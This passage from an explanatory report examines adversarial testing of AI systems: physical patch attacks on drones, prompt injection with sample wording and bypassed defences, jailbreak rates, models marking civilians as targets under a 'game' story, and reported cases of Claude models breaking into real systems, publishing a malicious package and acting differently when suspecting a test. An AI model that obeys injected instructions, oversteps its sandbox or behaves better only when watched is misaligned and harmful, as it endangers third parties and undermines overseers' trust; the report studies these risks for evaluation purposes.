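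The accident rate depends on more than the attack's success rate. Suppose, for illustration, that one journey in a million passes such a device, the attack works 96 per cent of the time, the other sensors fail to compensate in 10 per cent of those cases, and somebody is in the car's path in 5 per cent of those failures. Multiplying these gives about five accidents per billion journeys. An attacker who waits until somebody is in the road removes the last factor, which raises the rate to 96 per billion with the same equipment and attack success rate.

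### Drones, camouflage and steering

The published experiment closest to the drone example used drones that follow a person. Their software draws a box around the person and flies the drone forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on umbrellas that made the software shrink the box to a small part of the umbrella. The software responded as if the person were moving away and flew the drone closer.

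The tests covered three commercial drones, with ten flights each and no access to the drones' software. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 metres away came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in 60 per cent of flights and within 6 metres in 30 per cent, but never crashed. Two lighter drones that normally follow at about two metres crashed in 60 and 80 per cent of their flights. With only ten flights per drone, a result of 60 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 26 to 88 per cent.

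Only one of the umbrella designs, with a pattern resembling a standing person, worked on the commercial drones. Its average score had been 18 per cent when Xie and colleagues tried it on recorded video with research trackers other than the one they designed it for, so the laboratory figure understated the danger. They also report a 100 per cent success rate for a more refined design against trackers they had full access to, but in that test a person carried the drone by hand.

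The umbrella worked well at up to 20 metres and might work at 30 or 40, but the example drone flies at 50 metres or higher and looks for vehicles. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that printed patches placed on or near cars made an overhead detector much less effective. They identify distance, lighting, weather and the seasons as obstacles for the attacker. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) examines how well such patches still work when they go from screen to printed object.

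Camouflage that covers a whole vehicle should depend less on the viewing angle. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) describes a pattern that researchers designed in a driving simulator, printed on film and wrapped around a 1:18 scale model car. Its success rate was 66 to 73 per cent, depending on the group of detectors, which was lower than in the simulator, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones. In simulation, a pattern designed for an SUV also worked on a sports car and a minibus, which would help an attacker with several types of vehicle.

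Other attacks aim to control a vehicle rather than hide something from it. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a phone screen displaying a changing series of patches steered a test vehicle through the attackers' full sequence of movements in both physical settings tested. The patches also worked in most attempts against two driving models they weren't designed for. These were research models, so the result doesn't show that a production car would follow the patches.

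Qi Alfred Chen's group at the University of California, Irvine, took part in the stop-sign simulations, the tests of production cars, the lidar experiments and the umbrella flights. The group is more credible for having published results that weaken the case that such attacks work as well as results that strengthen it, but confirmation from other researchers would be useful. Evidence from real conflict is even scarcer. DARPA's *SABER*, a programme description from the US military's research agency, says that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings.

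### Defences against last year's attack

Like KataGo's defences, a camera system's defence can look strong until someone tries an adaptive attack, which is designed or adjusted after studying that defence. The longest record of this comes from image classifiers. In a paper that Talluri reviews, Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from a single machine-learning conference, ICLR 2018. These defences had obscured the gradient that attackers follow. An attack that relies on the gradient then fails to find errors, so the tester records the model as robust even though the errors are still there. An attacker who knows about the problem can approximate the gradient or search without it.

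In 2020, Croce and Hein assembled four attacks that need no tuning and ran them on more than 50 defended models. All but one of the models were less robust in these tests than their developers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. The set of attacks became a standard test, but a later attack did better on 16 of 20 defended models.

The same thing happened recently to a defence called diffusion purification, which adds random noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove the noise, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes with it. Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that earlier tests had calculated the gradients incorrectly and tried too few random draws. When they corrected both mistakes, the defence's robustness collapsed, even in versions that took a majority vote over several draws. Talluri measured a gap between average and worst-case robustness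 in 2026, which suggests that a good result against one kind of attack is still a weak guide to results against others.

In a physical example from the umbrella study, Xie and colleagues tested their first pattern against PercepGuard, which raises an alarm when the tracked box moves or changes shape in a way that does not fit a pedestrian. PercepGuard raised an alarm in 60.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent in normal tracking. When the researchers redesigned the pattern to take the defence into account, the figure fell to 2.8 per cent. The alarm rate of a second defence, which also checks body posture, fell from 88.8 to 52.4 per cent, below its rate of 66.3 per cent for a plain umbrella. The adapted patterns were at most about 10 points less effective at shrinking the box, and against one tracker they were more effective than the original.

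A mathematical guarantee would hold against new attacks of the kind it covers, but Xie and colleagues know of no such guarantee designed for trackers. Without one, the result of a defence test depends heavily on how much effort the attackers put in. If the drone team adds a filter that recognises netting, the team needs testers who have studied the filter and have time to try to design netting that evades it. The team should also report how long the testers spent.

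AI systems can already do some of that work. In a 2025 benchmark that Talluri describes, the best language-model agent broke 75 per cent of image-classifier defences written as simplified exercises, but only 13 per cent of those in researchers' own code. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so an attacker without an expert could probably now break more of the second group.

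## Attacks on language models and the agents built on them

Text reaches a language model exactly as someone typed it, whereas distance, light and the camera alter a pattern on a truck before it reaches the detector. If one wording fails, the attacker can send another a few seconds later. Because the input is ordinary language, the attacker needs no printer and often no copy of the model.

### Instructions in other people's text

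Suppose the drone's unit adds an AI agent, which is a language model that can use tools such as a mailbox or a database. Every evening the agent reads the detector's log and the day's emails from local contacts, then writes a report for the commander. A truck crew learns the mailbox's address and sends an email about a blocked bridge. The last paragraph of the email says that a new rule requires the evening report to omit detections on the northern road. If the agent complies, the report will leave out the crew's trucks, even though the detector marked every one.

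The crew has carried out a prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of tests the AI company Anthropic ran on one of its Claude models, defines this as hiding malicious instructions in websites, emails or files that an agent processes for a user, so that the agent takes them for the user's commands. The attack is possible because the model receives everything as one long text, including the developer's standing instructions, the commander's request, the log and the emails. Developers can label the parts and train the model to respect the labels, but they cannot yet guarantee that it will ignore a command placed in the log or an email.

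In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user tries to make the model produce something its developer has forbidden. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, point out that jailbreaks are mostly used to get content that could harm the public, while prompt injections harm a particular user, for example by leaking private data, deleting files or sending emails in the user's name.

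The unit could test its agent on 3,000 ordinary emails and find no errors, but it would learn as little about how the agent would handle the truck crew's email as it learns about netted trucks from the drone's clean record.

### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

A developer can add hostile emails to the trial by collecting texts that fooled earlier models, sending them to the new agent and counting how many still work. This test is easy to run and repeat, but real attackers who notice that a text no longer works will change it, as the truck crews did when they switched from net A to net B.

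Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods that could adjust to each one. The published attack success rates for most of these defences had been near zero.

Their attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes texts, tries them on the defended model, scores how close each came to the goal, and uses the best ones to produce the next batch. In one version, a program follows gradients, as in attacks on image classifiers. In another, a language model is trained by reinforcement learning to write better attacks. In a third, an evolutionary search program uses a language model to vary the texts. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand.

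| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to set trusted text apart | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt that a program has optimised against known attacks | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
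| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter out suspicious text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text distracts a model from a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

These rates are the share of test cases in which the attack eventually worked, not the share of single attempts that worked. The fixed attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, had rates as low as 1 per cent against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign.

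The successful texts explain some of the difference. One that got past Prompt Sandwiching claimed that company policy required a one-time check before the agent could write to an outside channel. The check was to invite a stranger into the company's chat workspace. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, which doesn't help when the text presents the malicious action as a step towards fulfilling that request. Another text, which got past a filter, merely mentioned a policy that anybody who moved a calendar appointment had to delete a certain temporary file. A filter strict enough to stop sentences like that would also stop much genuine office email.

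MELON, a cleverer defense, runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the outside text must have caused it, so MELON raises an alarm. The search program had no information about MELON at first, but it still found texts that happened to work only in the normal run. When the researchers gave it a description of MELON, it soon wrote texts that told any system producing a summary to ignore the hidden instructions.

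Some of the conditions favoured the attackers. The search program could see the filters' confidence scores, which a truck crew could not. Nasr and colleagues also assumed plentiful computing power and did not try to measure how much each attack needed, so the table shows only that the defences can fail. They used different benchmarks for different defences, so a defence with a rate of 71 per cent on one benchmark is not necessarily better than a defence with 90 per cent on another. They agree that filters are worth having against casual attackers.

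But people with much less feedback also succeeded, producing 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 123 on the filters at their strictest setting. On a subset of the tests, the search program succeeded in 69 per cent of cases and the competitors, taken together, in all of them. That comparison favours the competitors, however, because there were hundreds of them and only one program.

### One per cent, a hundred times

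If each independent attempt on a language model has probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same formula as for making a false traffic sign appear. When p is 1 per cent, 69 attempts give an attacker an even chance of success, and 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
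| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 18% | 86% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are seldom independent, so the true chance of success can be higher or lower than the formula gives. If an attack always works on 1 per cent of an agent's tasks and never works on the rest, the success rate is 1 per cent after one attempt or 100. The chance is higher than the formula gives if the attacker learns from earlier attempts. For example, if the first 50 attempts each have a 1 per cent chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from them to raise it to 5 per cent for each of the next 50, the chance of at least one success is 95 per cent.

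An attacker can also spread the attempts across many targets. Somebody who sends one email to 10,000 agents with a 1 per cent success rate can expect to take over about 100 of them. The attack would be worthwhile for the sender even though the owner of any one agent would consider a 1 per cent risk small.

A large public competition in 2025 let attackers make as many attempts as they wanted. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou and colleagues (2025) report attack success rates near 100 per cent across many models and types of task, and stress that the attackers did not rely on rare edge cases. They turned the results into the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which developers have since used to measure progress.

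Resistance to prompt injection has improved a lot. In the spring of 2026, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran ART on Claude Mythos Preview, using 19 scenarios. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a single attempt succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 18 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. After 100 attempts the success rate was still near zero, whereas the formula predicts 9.5 per cent. The rare successes therefore probably came from one or two weak spots rather than from a small chance of failure in every scenario. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's tests, that the model had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

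These figures are much better than any in the 2025 studies. Part of the improvement may be specific to the benchmark, because developers have had time to prepare for attacks like those in the competition. Results against adaptive attackers are therefore more informative. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog's digest of the June system card, gives a success rate of 0.41 per cent for adaptive prompt injections against Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, down from 2.09 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario.

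The risk implied by the 0.41 per cent success rate depends on whether it was measured per scenario or per attempt. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, an attacker who makes 200 attempts will nearly always fail. If it is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the attempts are independent, the same attacker has a 56 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. For Opus 4.8, the chance on the same assumptions would be over 98 per cent.

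Adaptive attacks also remain more effective than fixed ones for jailbreaks. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an independent test of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. Three other models judged each apparent success by majority vote. Fixed tricks for disguising a request hardly ever worked. The strongest adaptive method, which builds new attempts from its most promising wordings, got a harmful answer from Opus 4.8 for 11.5 per cent of the requests, or about 900.

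A newer model can be worse than older ones in some respects. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors. The standing instructions that Anthropic adds on its website improved the results, but companies that build products on the model have to write their own instructions. Testing the model alone can therefore give a different result from testing a product built on it.

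### Three tests of the same applications

In the pilot of its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), NIST put the same applications through red teaming and field testing. This gave it a chance to check the expectation that red teams would report worse results than field testers.

Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to the abstract of its report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. Each was a chatbot for at least one of three jobs: discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around a diet, or planning a journey. The subjects are harmless stand-ins, so a plot twist, for example, takes the place of private or dangerous information.

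In model testing, the chatbots answered a prepared list of questions. In red teaming, people tried to "break" the rules about what a chatbot should reveal. In field testing, people used the chatbots to get information they might actually want, in what NIST calls "pseudo-real world conditions". Annotators then went through the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) combined the results into scores from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk, and published three examples:

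| Type of test | Journey planner | Television chatbot | Meal planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Red teaming produced the worst score for only one of the three systems. The television chatbot did worst with ordinary users, scoring 4.29 with them and 3.55 with the red team (higher is worse), and the meal planner did worst on the prepared questions.

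The television chatbot's two scores do not show that ordinary users were more dangerous to it than attackers were. Each score is the average of a part from the annotators and a part from the testers. The annotators' part was 3.75 for red teaming and 3.58 for field testing, which suggests that the red team did slightly more damage. The testers' part was 3.34 for red teaming and 5.00 for field testing, which made the overall score worse for field testing.

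The two groups of testers answered different questions. The red teamers' part of the score was based on how many of their attacks worked and how relevant the chatbot's answers were. Field testers rated the chatbot's information, among other things, and gave it middling marks for being helpful, complete and satisfying. Its risk score for revealing spoilers was 0, meaning that it had revealed none to them.

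For one item, the annotators rated directly whether a chatbot had broken its rules. Scores were worse in red teaming than in field testing for all three applications: 3.87 against 3.42 for the journey planner, 5.40 against 3.26 for the television chatbot, and 4.24 against 2.50 for the meal planner. Even this item is an imperfect measure of attackers' success, because a chatbot also breaks the rules if it withholds something it is allowed to reveal.

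The pilot gives a good reason not to replace field tests with red teaming. People trying to extract a plot twist have no reason to notice that the chatbot is unhelpful about everything else. The pilot provides much weaker evidence about how risky attackers are in general. All the tests together produced only 508 annotated conversations, and NIST warns against comparing the three applications because each had a different job. The annotators also had trouble deciding what counted as a failure. Before calibration, in 111 of 741 judgements (15 per cent), they could not tell whether a chatbot had broken a rule. Conversations often lack a reference like the truck's known position, which a drone team can use to check a detection.

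### Drone pictures with a different story

Language models that accept images can also look for vehicles and people in drone footage. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) examines whether commercial models would do so as part of a weapons system. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, built a three-dimensional scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, placed almost 200 camera views in it, and asked models to mark targets. The scene included soldiers and armoured vehicles as well as civilians, journalists and ambulances. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that Vals AI tested 14 models from eight developers.

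The attacker types the request here, so this is a jailbreak rather than a prompt injection. This attacker wants the model to mark targets, whereas the truck crew wants the detector to leave its truck unmarked.

*AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the models identified targets when first asked, and almost all did so once the researchers told them it was a game. Vals AI reports that the models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. In a longer exercise, most models kept reporting people even after receiving pictures of casualties at the places they had reported. No separate filter blocked any request.

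The effect of the game story varied greatly between models. According to figures quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra marked at least one target in 6 per cent of its responses to the plain request and 92 per cent of its responses with the game story. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 36 and 82 per cent. Somebody who tested only the plain request would have judged GPT-6 Astra far more cautious than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it was less cautious with the game story.

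A jailbreak story has little effect on a model that already complies with the plain request. In a test with satellite pictures of Minab, the Iranian town where a US strike hit a primary school in February 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a potential target in 22 of 32 trials with the plain request and in 23 of 32 with the game story, according to IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*. A test of refusals would find no weakness to jailbreaks here, even though the model marked the school in most trials with either prompt.

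Vals AI's percentages count responses that marked at least one target, including those that correctly marked a tank. Vals AI did not measure how accurately the models found targets or how well they would work in a real weapons system. Whether marking a tank is a failure depends on the claim being tested. A developer that forbids military use of a public model wants it to refuse, while an army that bought a model for this purpose would regard a refusal as a missed vehicle. Both would presumably count a marked ambulance as a failure.

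### When the model takes a test for real, or the reverse

The game story gives a model a false reason to treat its answers as having no consequences. Cybersecurity testers sometimes give one by accident.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional company's computers. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

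In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used a password from one of them to get into a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that all this was part of a simulation.

In July, Anthropic had largely accepted that explanation and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It changed its mind after researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, given single outputs from the incident without the history, were much more likely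 to recognise them as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed the task to continue, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed from what the model wrote.

The other models behaved differently. An unreleased research model checked whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and stopped as soon as it discovered the mistake. Stopping may have been luck, since the model usually continued when researchers reran the episode. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional company's name.

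Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed behaviour this serious. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Anthropic has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and two newer models about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30 per cent means for real systems.

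In a further case, the UK AI Security Institute had connected Mythos 5 to the internet on purpose, so a configuration error can't explain what happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In all of these tests, the developers had switched off the public models' cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything.

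A model could also behave better in a test than in real use if it recognises the test and acts more carefully. This would be harder to discover because the results would look good. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, took part in more than 1,800 exercises in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for testing software. Most of the exercises had no solution inside the sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used files or passwords from outside in 3.1 per cent of them, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. It also more often voiced suspicion that it was in a test than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the fall may be real improvement and some may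 be the model recognising the exercise, and the percentages alone can't separate the two.

The effect can be large even if the model rarely treats real work as a test. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 1 per cent of the tasks it treats as tests and 30 per cent of those it treats as real. If it treats every test and one in 50 real tasks as tests, testers will measure a harm rate of 1 per cent, while users will experience a rate of about 29 per cent. If the two rates are reversed, testers will measure 30 per cent and users will experience about 1.6 per cent.

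The drone's detector does not have this problem, because it processes a truck the same way in a trial and in an operation. But the truck crew can influence whether the task of the agent that writes the evening report seems to be a trial or an operation. For example, the crew could begin its email by saying that all messages received that day are part of an exercise.

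## Military trials and operation against an enemy

An army that wanted the drone would run its own trials before relying on it. Armed forces usually test new equipment in two stages. In developmental testing, engineers check whether it meets its specification, for example whether the battery lasts 30 minutes and the detector finds 99 per cent of the vehicles in a set of test images. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the equipment, and testers assess whether it helps the soldiers carry out a mission. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out how US forces should test AI-enabled and autonomous systems, divides that question into effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality. A drone that finds every truck may still be unsuitable because soldiers can't carry it up a hill with the rest of their equipment.

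The drone team's 3,000 passes fall between the two stages, because the team flew the real drone outdoors but with no enemy and no soldiers carrying out a mission. Soldiers can change the outcome by how they treat the equipment. In DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, at least one pilot turned the assistant off before it could help, according to TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

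### What an opposing force tests

In an exercise, some soldiers play the enemy. If they follow a script and drive over the same bridge at ten o'clock every morning, the other side learns how well it does against that script. A free opposing force chooses its own routes, timing and tricks. The US Army keeps a permanent one, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, at its National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California. Freedberg reports in *California wargames show Army's electronic weakness* that the regiment uses simulated bullets but real radio jamming against visiting units, which often struggle to keep fighting with backup systems once they lose their networks.

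Jamming drowns out a radio or satellite signal with noise, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. Camouflage and decoys change the image that a detector receives, which jamming and spoofing do not. Camouflage makes real vehicles harder to recognise, and decoys give the detector false vehicles to mark. Suppose an area contains 10 trucks and 30 decoys, and the detector marks all the trucks and half the decoys. Its miss rate is zero, but only 10 of its 25 marks are real trucks. Counter-AI methods, such as poisoned training data or a printed pattern designed against a particular model, target the learned component itself.

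An exercise against an opposing force that is free to choose its tactics is not necessarily an adversarial test of an AI component. Blackhorse wants to win the battle, so if shooting the drone's operators is easier than fooling the detector, it will shoot the operators. The detector will then finish the exercise with no recorded failures because nobody tried to fool it. To test the detector, the opposing soldiers would have to know about it and have time and materials to work against it. The unit using the detector would also have to keep it switched on, and somebody would have to record the actual position of every vehicle.

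The result of an exercise depends heavily on who plays the enemy. In April 2026, a US armoured brigade met Ukrainian drone units in an exercise at Hohenfels, Germany. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Ukrainians had "easily spotted and defeated" the Americans. One of the American company commanders responded in Task & Purpose. His article, *My unit took on Ukraine's 'Nemesis' drone hunters. Here's what really happened*, describes the exercise as a ten-day training event. Whichever account is fairer, the outcome reflects how one brigade fared against unusually experienced crews, and nobody could calculate a failure rate for a piece of equipment from it. The same brigade with the same vehicles might have done well against a less experienced opposing force.

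### The Mojave, July 2026

The Army's largest recent trial of this kind was Project Convergence Capstone 6, held at Fort Irwin in July 2026. About 9,700 soldiers fought a simulated battle against Blackhorse, day and night, for ten days. Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة* says Blackhorse played the Chinese army. The Army also tested nearly 100 technologies, including Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), software that shares maps, orders and sensor data.

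In October, the Wall Street Journal reported that much of the new equipment had performed poorly, and 凤凰网 published a detailed Chinese-language account of that report. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) is based on four days at the exercise and interviews with the soldiers who flew the drones. Together, the two accounts give enough detail to sort most of the problems by cause. In the table, "environment" means that heat, wind or terrain stopped the equipment working, and "enemy action" means that the opposing force did.

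| Problem | Reported cause | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anduril's Bolt-M drone overheated and had to land | Strong sun and about 43°C | Environment |
| Servers overheated, and batteries ran down and would not charge | Heat | Environment |
| Drones lost contact with their operators | Desert ridges blocked the signal | Environment |
| The video feed became unreliable | Jamming by the opposing force | Enemy action |
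| A drone made by Theiss took ten minutes to take off after its battery had charged | The maker suggests an old battery, untrained soldiers or another company's radio part | Unclear |
| A swarm of five small drones had to turn back | Three helicopters carrying senior officials entered the same airspace | The Army's own side |

No AI component gave a wrong answer in any of these cases. According to 凤凰网, soldiers flew the drones without full autonomy or any AI assistance, and for at most half their maximum flying time. That may describe only the flights that journalists watched, because DefenseScoop mentions automatic target tracking on some drones and software that let one soldier fly three at once. But the soldiers told DefenseScoop that they identified targets themselves, from the video. The exercise therefore provides much evidence about batteries, radios and cooling, but very little about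 whether a detector can find vehicles that an enemy is trying to hide.

Even heat can affect how far test results carry over. Anduril's Bolt-M drone overheated at the exercise, although a spokesperson said the company had already tested it in hot and cold conditions. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett, who flew it, found that the risk grew the longer it stayed in the air, which is a serious drawback for a drone that has to search for targets. The earlier tests may have been cooler or shorter, or may have involved less hovering. A longer trial in the right desert would have exposed the problem even without an enemy. Another drone at the exercise, the water-cooled Perimeter 8, worked day and night.

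Jamming should not change the vehicle detector's miss rate if the pilot stays at the same height. But soldiers got their video back by flying higher, out of the jammers' reach. If the pilot of the example drone climbs from 120 metres to 240, a truck takes up a quarter as many pixels, and the drone is above the range of heights for which its makers designed the detector. The enemy would then have caused extra misses without knowing that the detector existed.

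Some of the opposition at Fort Irwin existed only in software. The U.S. Army's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* describes a system that links live forces with simulators operated by people and with computer-generated units. This is a sensible way to load a command network with more enemy units than the Army could bring to the desert. But computer-generated units can't test a drone's camera, because there is no physical vehicle to photograph or cover with netting.

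A drone also helped Lieutenant Nicholas LeClair's platoon, which had lost two of its armoured vehicles and was hiding in a valley. The platoon used it to find and destroy passing enemy vehicles without showing itself. Senior Army leaders called the exercise a success. At the previous exercise in the series, squad leader Sergeant Brian Ward tried software that picks out possible targets in a small drone's video, and called it "a game changer" in the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*. His endorsement is useful evidence that the software helps people search, but he could not have known how many targets it had missed.

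### Deciding who or what caused a failure

The labels in the table are easier to apply after an event than during it. In recent tests of NGC2, monitoring tools detected one application behaving strangely and automatically cut it off while investigators worked out whether somebody had compromised it, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Until they found out, the event could have been an attack or an ordinary fault.

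At Fort Irwin, the Army kept manufacturers out of the training area so that soldiers would fight without their help. This made the trial more realistic but its failures harder to explain. One soldier reported that Teledyne's Rogue 1 drone took up to ten minutes to set up and had a 30-second lag. A Teledyne spokesperson called the lag "suspect", questioned what specific problem the soldier had with the set-up, and said the company had been given very little time to train the operators. The soldier may have been slow, or the drone may be awkward to assemble. Either counts as a system failure in an operational test, but only awkward assembly is a reason to change the drone.

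The Army's evaluators try to settle such questions by matching soldiers' complaints with digital logs. They concentrated on NGC2, and in August they told DefenseScoop that they had no results to share yet. For an AI detector, the logs would need to include the original video as well as the detector's output. Without the video, nobody could tell whether a missed truck had been under netting, in shadow or in plain view.

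In June 2025, testers at the Army's Yukon Training Area in Alaska exposed two prototype loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it, to jamming and false satellite signals. Defense-Aerospace's *Alaska Trial Exposes GPS Jamming Vulnerabilities in U.S. Attack Drone Programs* (2025) reports that both failed faster than anyone there had expected. The testers were playing the enemy, and their interference disabled the drones' navigation. Flights with a clear satellite signal would not have revealed this problem, however many were flown. The trial did not show how well either weapon recognised targets, because a drone that cannot find its way to a target has no chance to recognise it.

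### Ninety per cent confident, 25 per cent right

The best-known military example of an AI component failing outside its usual conditions did not involve an enemy. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described it at a public event in 2021. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) included the story in its December news digest.

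An experimental program had learned to recognise a single surface-to-surface missile, seen at an angle. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was 90 per cent confident in its answers.

The 90 per cent was the program's own confidence, although people sometimes retell the result as a fall in accuracy from 90 to 25 per cent. Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the original conditions and indicated only that the program had performed well. A user who receives 100 detections, each with a confidence of 90 per cent, will expect about ten errors and get about 75. Discarding the low-confidence detections will not help, because the wrong ones have high confidence too.

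This was a case of distribution shift in which the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, so the result does not show which change caused the poor performance. Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, explained that such programs become "brittle" when developers train them on too many images from one viewpoint and too few from others. Armed forces find this hard to fix because pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much scarcer than pictures of pedestrians. Developers can generate artificial images, but these reintroduce the reality gap between simulated and real scenes.

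An enemy could cause the same shift deliberately. If the detector works well on slanting views from aircraft but badly on views from directly overhead, an enemy could use air defences to keep the aircraft away, leaving the user with satellite pictures taken from overhead. Simpson's figures give at best a rough idea of how much an enemy could gain this way, because he described a single test of an experimental program and did not say how many images it involved.

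### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

A group of US Marines set out to defeat a detector meant to warn infantry squads that people were approaching. The detector was part of Squad X, a programme intended to give squads artificial intelligence "as a true partner" (DARPA, 2019). Phil Root of DARPA told the story to Paul Scharre for his book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it.

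For six days, the Marines walked around in front of the system so that the engineers could collect data and train it. On the seventh day, Root turned the exercise into a game that any Marine could win by touching the robot without being detected. Two of them somersaulted for 300 metres. Another two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling. One stripped a fir tree and held it in front of himself as he walked. All eight Marines reached the robot undetected.

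Scharre uses the episode to explain distributional shift, because the system had learned what walking people look like and the Marines showed it something else. That correctly explains what went wrong inside the detector, but the Marines chose the somersaults and the box to get past it, so this was an adversarial scenario and the failure should be classed as enemy action. Distributional shift also produced the Air Force's 25 per cent. The two cases differ in who chose the new conditions, and therefore in how often to expect them, since people rarely somersault towards a squad unless they are trying to evade detection.

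The Marines did not have a copy of the model and did not need one. They had learned roughly what the system detected by watching it for a week, and they had a day to try their ideas. Their threat model is much closer to the truck crew's than to that of a laboratory attacking a captured drone.

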